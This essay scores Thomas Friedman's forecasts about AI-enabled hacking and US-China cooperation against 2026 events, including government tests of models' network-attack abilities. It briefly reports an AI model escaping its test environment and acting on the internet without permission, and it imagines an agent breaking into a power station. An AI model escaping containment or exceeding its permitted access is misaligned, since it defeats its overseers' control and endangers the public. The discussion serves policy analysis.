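Friedman later dropped his prediction that censorship would hold China back, without saying so. His March 2025 column in the Oman Observer calls the United States and China "the two superpowers closing in on AGI", and his case for cooperation depends on their being near equals. Washington would have much less reason to bargain with Beijing over AI if China were far behind.

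### How far the hacking ability has spread

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 companies, because it had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, Friedman (2026) warned that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist group and small country could hack any major infrastructure system. He said he was "really not being hyperbolic" in claiming that children could do it by accident, and imagined a child telling his mother that he and his friends had taken down the power grid after school.

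Friedman's own warning was conditional, but Mundie told him that the democratisation was about to happen and that hackers would "inevitably" get such tools. Anthropic had already said in the announcement Friedman quotes that it would not be long before these capabilities spread, so the idea did not originate with either man.

Hacking ability like that of Mythos Preview spread to another AI company in 23 days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. In a separate set of very difficult hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos 68.6 per cent,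 according to Digital Today. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 also finished the network attack, though the simulated network had no active defences.

AISI's explanation supports Mundie's view that the spread was inevitable. AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, so a company that improves a model's coding will tend to make it better at hacking too, even without intending to.

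The most capable models have since become much better at hacking. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The median cost was $168, which even two people working alone could easily afford.

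However, they would have trouble getting the same model, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions. Nobody was defending the network either, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Results on real products are also less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on attacking real software and hardware. Its success rate on the challenges rated hard was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

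Hacking ability is more likely to reach the cave through open-weight models, since their users can strip out the safeguards. In 2025 these models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but says it can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. If the 2025 lag held, an open model would match Mythos Preview at hacking between October 2026 and February 2027. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, inside that window, but Kimi's hacking score comes from a different test, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese model has caught up. The deadline for Friedman's "soon" is May 2028, and he seems likely to be right. He did not foresee that a Chinese company would weaken its own model's hacking skills without any agreement between the two governments, although outsiders may be able to train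 those skills back in.

His bet on Gemini is harder to judge. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all got into real computer systems during security tests over the summer. Most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The tests show that Gemini can break into systems, but they don't show whether it can find new flaws as well as Mythos does.

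The line about the cave, from the May column in The New York Times, is the most memorable of these warnings and the hardest to check, because "could" sets no deadline and even a failed attack would count as an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more checkable warning in November. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so readers will be able to judge whether it was right by the end of 2028.

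### The clearest success: criminals with better tools

Friedman's strongest prediction, made in September 2025, was about "super-empowered" criminals. It was conditional on the United States and China failing to agree on a way to keep AI devices safe, and they had built no such system when the attacks increased a year later.

For most of that year, Friedman's prediction seemed premature. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still hadn't seen one on 3 November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, even though the maintainers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had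 begun in September.

Other countries noticed much the same thing. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

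The verdict is "partly" mainly because of the British account of how the attackers work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that criminals had paired automated tools meant for testing a client's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", the agency said, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical criminal couldn't already obtain. This is a kind of super-empowerment, since attackers who can try many more targets are more dangerous, but it differs from the kind Friedman described in April, when he imagined amateurs defeating the best-protected systems in the world.

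Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, made a rival forecast a week after Mythos appeared. He compared AI to better lock cutters in a city where many bikes have no lock, and concluded that "more bikes will be stolen, but only marginally so." The British findings support his point about unlocked bikes. The Japanese figures, if AI explains much of them, suggest that he was wrong about "marginally", because AI also made it easier to find unprotected targets. Friedman was closer on the amount of crime, though Albergotti was closer on the method.

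There is less evidence for the rest of Friedman's list. He named drug dealers, terrorists and "misinformation warriors" as well as hackers, but the autumn warnings are about computer intrusions, and they don't show either country being destabilised. The order of events also contradicts his slogan that "bad guys are always early adopters", since the surge in patches came first. Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start, which Mundie wanted other companies and governments to copy, may have contributed to that surge. The defenders' advantage might not last. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expected attacks to grow as a result.

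### Friedman beside other forecasters

Friedman's alarm about the pace of AI looks more reasonable when compared with the record of professional forecasters. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September.

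AISI also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster projection too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

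Friedman gets only limited credit from this comparison. Todd and AISI published numbers, so their errors can be measured, while Friedman's "faster than you think" is too vague to score that way. But the comparison does weaken the complaint that his sources are too close to the industry, because the industry's leaders predicted the speed of progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. They had no such record on crime, which Todd's scoring doesn't cover. There, Friedman's warnings about ordinary hackers have held up better than his warnings about children and power grids.

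## Predictions about relations between the United States and China

The rise in AI-assisted attacks gave Washington and Beijing much the problem that Friedman had predicted. His prediction that AI would also bring them together is easier to check than most of his claims, because Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and officials on both sides described the results. The table uses the same verdicts as before and again takes "very soon" to mean within two years.

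| Date | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI will drive the two countries "closer together, not farther apart" | Too vague to check (no date or measure) |
| September 2025 | They will cooperate "at a depth our two countries have never attempted before" | Too vague to check (no deadline), and nowhere near happening yet |
| September 2025 | The need for cooperation will become "ever more apparent each month" | Partly borne out |
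| September 2025 | Without trust in each other's AI products, trade will "very soon" shrink to soybeans and soy sauce | Too early, but probably wrong |
| May 2026 | The Beijing summit "could be the most significant encounter" between the countries' leaders since 1972 | Too vague to check ("could"), though the summit failed the test he set for it |
| November 2026 | Both countries will fully grasp the scale of AI in 2027 | Too early |

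Friedman set no deadline for his two central claims, but the 2026 meetings can at least show whether the two governments have started moving in the direction he expected.

### Three summits and a telephone line

The two governments started with very little agreement on AI. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's officials were slow to build on this, and in July 2026 they were still planning the first AI dialogue of his second term, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

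The week before the Beijing summit in May, Friedman wrote in his New York Times column that it could matter more than any meeting since Nixon met Mao. For the summit to succeed, he said, Trump and Xi had to go beyond talking about AI and decide to work together on it at once, because "later will be too late".

They met on 14 and 15 May. The official American list of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and Iran, but not AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, answering a question at a briefing, said the two leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Before the summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing*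 (2026) discussed whether the meeting could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. An agreement to talk later is procedural, so the summit failed Friedman's test.

The two countries went further during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, agreeing to establish an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super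 intelligence", although the Chinese list still calls it AI.

A working incident channel could be very useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the controls of a Chinese power station. Chinese officials would need to find out within hours whether this was an accident or an attack, and have some reason to believe the answer. Someone would have to be available to respond at any time of day, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and which technical details each will share. The published terms include none of these arrangements.

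It isn't clear that the channel works or amounts to much. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) cites a Politico report suggesting that it may just let Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier phone each other in a crisis. It also cites a WIRED report on a more formal version, which Trump had not approved and China had not clearly agreed to. Xinhua's list partly resolves the doubt about China because it records the country's agreement to establish a channel, but it doesn't show that one is running.

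The two leaders apparently went further in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer takes ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets. The evidence for the new understanding is also weaker, since it rests on Bessent's television interview, whereas officials spent months negotiating the wording in 2024. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)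 notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

The Shenzhen understanding also has little to do with the danger that was supposed to unite the two countries. Friedman was thinking of terrorists and hackers who threaten both, but a rule about military operations mainly protects the United States and China from each other. The understanding suggests that rivals can agree about AI, but it doesn't show that a common enemy made them do so.

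### Competing harder at the same time

On 22 September, the day before Xi's visit began, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Prescott reports that after meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The speech doesn't contradict Friedman, because a president can oppose global rules and still make a deal with one country. Trump's later statement is worse for Friedman's prediction, because leaving AI as it is would rule out most of the reasons for such a deal.

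Xi asks for coordination much more readily. In Shenzhen he called on the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. But he hasn't offered to slow down either, and *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) explains why he has little reason to. Chinese models seem to be catching up, and China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. It can also connect data centres to the grid without a political fight, whereas local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American projects in the first quarter of 2026. Agreeing to a slowdown now would limit China just as these advantages start to matter.

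American proposals have probably made China more suspicious. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace their work on the most advanced AI and for tighter export controls to preserve the democracies' lead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering.

Friedman anticipated this reluctance, writing in September 2025 that neither country would be "eager to impose many, if any, constraints" on its own AI industry. But he expected the shared danger to outweigh that reluctance, and so far it hasn't.

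On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules extend to data centres in other countries, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power they couldn't buy. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls the rules the most serious effort to close such loopholes, though she thinks significant ones remain. The rules followed a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which may explain their timing, but they also fit a longer American effort to stay ahead.

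Bessent's defence of that effort is the evidence that fits Friedman's prediction least well. In the interview where he described the military understanding, he also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Friedman and Mundie had expected cyberattacks to bring the two governments together, but Bessent treats them as a reason to compete harder.

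The weakness in the comparison with Nixon and Mao is that the new danger comes from the two countries' own companies. In practice, when criminals use a Chinese model, an American official can blame China for making it and then ask for more of the chip controls that China resents.

Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious of Washington's motives, according to Asia Times (2026). They said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. In late July China also helped to launch an intergovernmental organisation centred on open-source models. Friedman wanted the two powers to create one zone of trusted AI and invite other countries to join. García Herrero expects separate American and Chinese clubs, which is closer to the "digital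 autarky" Friedman warned about.

AI doesn't seem to have caused the warmer relations between the United States and China in 2026. The leaders had been repairing relations after a trade war, and trade, rare earths and Iran took up much more of the published results than AI did. AI has given the two countries' officials something new to discuss, and the military understanding could matter if both armed forces follow it. Cooperation and rivalry over AI both increased, and the new chip rules had immediate practical effects that the incident channel has yet to match.

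The claim about depth looks weaker still. In the 1980s, American and Chinese intelligence services cooperated on listening posts in western China that monitored Soviet missile tests. For years they shared secret equipment and data against a common enemy. Nothing the two governments have announced on AI is close to that level of cooperation. Friedman also predicted that they would cooperate "with equal energy" to their competition, but in 2026 the two are clearly not equal.

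His prediction that the need for cooperation would become more obvious did better. During the week of Xi's visit, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. Prescott argues that some understanding between the two countries is now urgent, and several European governments have called for controls on the most advanced models. Even Trump, who had compared worries about AI safety to "hoaxes" at the United Nations, acknowledged in Shenzhen that the technology had harmful elements that need careful management. China's Foreign Ministry also recorded him calling for cooperation on it. The verdict is only "partly" because progress wasn't monthly and leaders who see the need more clearly haven't done much more about it.

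### Soybeans and soy sauce

Friedman made the trade prediction in two forms. One was a joke he had told economists in Beijing about a nightmare in which it was 2030 and the two countries could sell each other only soybeans and soy sauce. The joke isn't a forecast, but he also seriously predicted that trade would be reduced to those goods "very soon" if the countries cannot trust each other's AI products, which sets a deadline of September 2027.

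Some trade was already moving this way. In January 2025, eight months before the column, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to keep Chinese software out of internet-connected cars from the 2027 model year and some Chinese hardware out from 2030. The department feared that such cars could send data to China or let someone there interfere with them. Friedman made the same argument about hip implants, which are much less common than cars. He had identified a real trend, though he wasn't the first to notice it.

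Friedman expected buyers to refuse products that might spy on them, and the trade in AI chips partly fits that prediction. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own. Trade is limited on both sides, but the American limits come mainly from a wish to stay ahead.

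Most other trade news in 2026 went against what he had predicted. In May, China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, reopened its market to American beef and promised to buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year, in addition to soybeans. In September it agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two countries also plan to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, although they had not finalised the cuts by late November.

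China may not keep all of these promises. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on the other farm goods. This slightly supports the joke. But soybean sales depend on politics too. Because of the trade war, China imported no American soybeans in September 2025, the month Friedman's column appeared.

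China's agreement to buy 200 airliners is the best evidence against the serious version of the prediction. Friedman names jet engines among the things that connected AI would turn into another TikTok, yet China agreed to the purchase without any shared system of trust. This may be because it has few other suppliers, and buyers often accept a product they don't fully trust when the alternative is worse or takes years to arrive.

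Price can have the same effect on AI itself. In autumn 2025, American models handled about 70 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between models. A year later their share was about 30 per cent, according to García Herrero, who attributes much of the change to cheap Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenRouter is only one service, and developers can run an open-weight Chinese model on American computers, which eases some worries about data. Still, many customers seem willing to use cheaper Chinese models, even though distrust was supposed to block trade in AI.

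The two governments have responded to distrust by separating sensitive goods from non-sensitive ones. Their new Board of Trade handles only "non-sensitive" products, such as food and holiday decorations, while separate rules restrict chips and connected cars. For Friedman's prediction to come true, AI would have to be in nearly everything, leaving almost no products that count as non-sensitive. That is very unlikely by September 2027, but it might look more plausible by 2030 if governments start to restrict ordinary appliances, such as toasters, the way they restrict connected cars.

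### What Friedman expects in 2027

The newest prediction is in Friedman (2026), *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, which El País of Uruguay published on 18 November, the day before the Shenzhen meeting. According to the summary above the column, in 2027 both countries will fully understand the scale of AI as both an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat. Newspaper editors usually write these summaries, so the wording may not be Friedman's.

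The claim includes a date, which is an improvement, but no way to tell whether a country has understood. A speech by either president would be too weak a test, since Xi already gives such speeches. A fairer test would be whether both governments accept some disadvantage because of the danger, for example by letting outsiders test their companies' models or delaying a release. The date also fits poorly with the claim in the May 2026 column that later would be too late, since full understanding would not come until 2027.

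Trump and Xi have one more meeting planned this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It hasn't taken place as of 5 December, so it doesn't affect the verdicts. The tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce seem to depend on the meeting. The two sides extended the truce by only two months in September.
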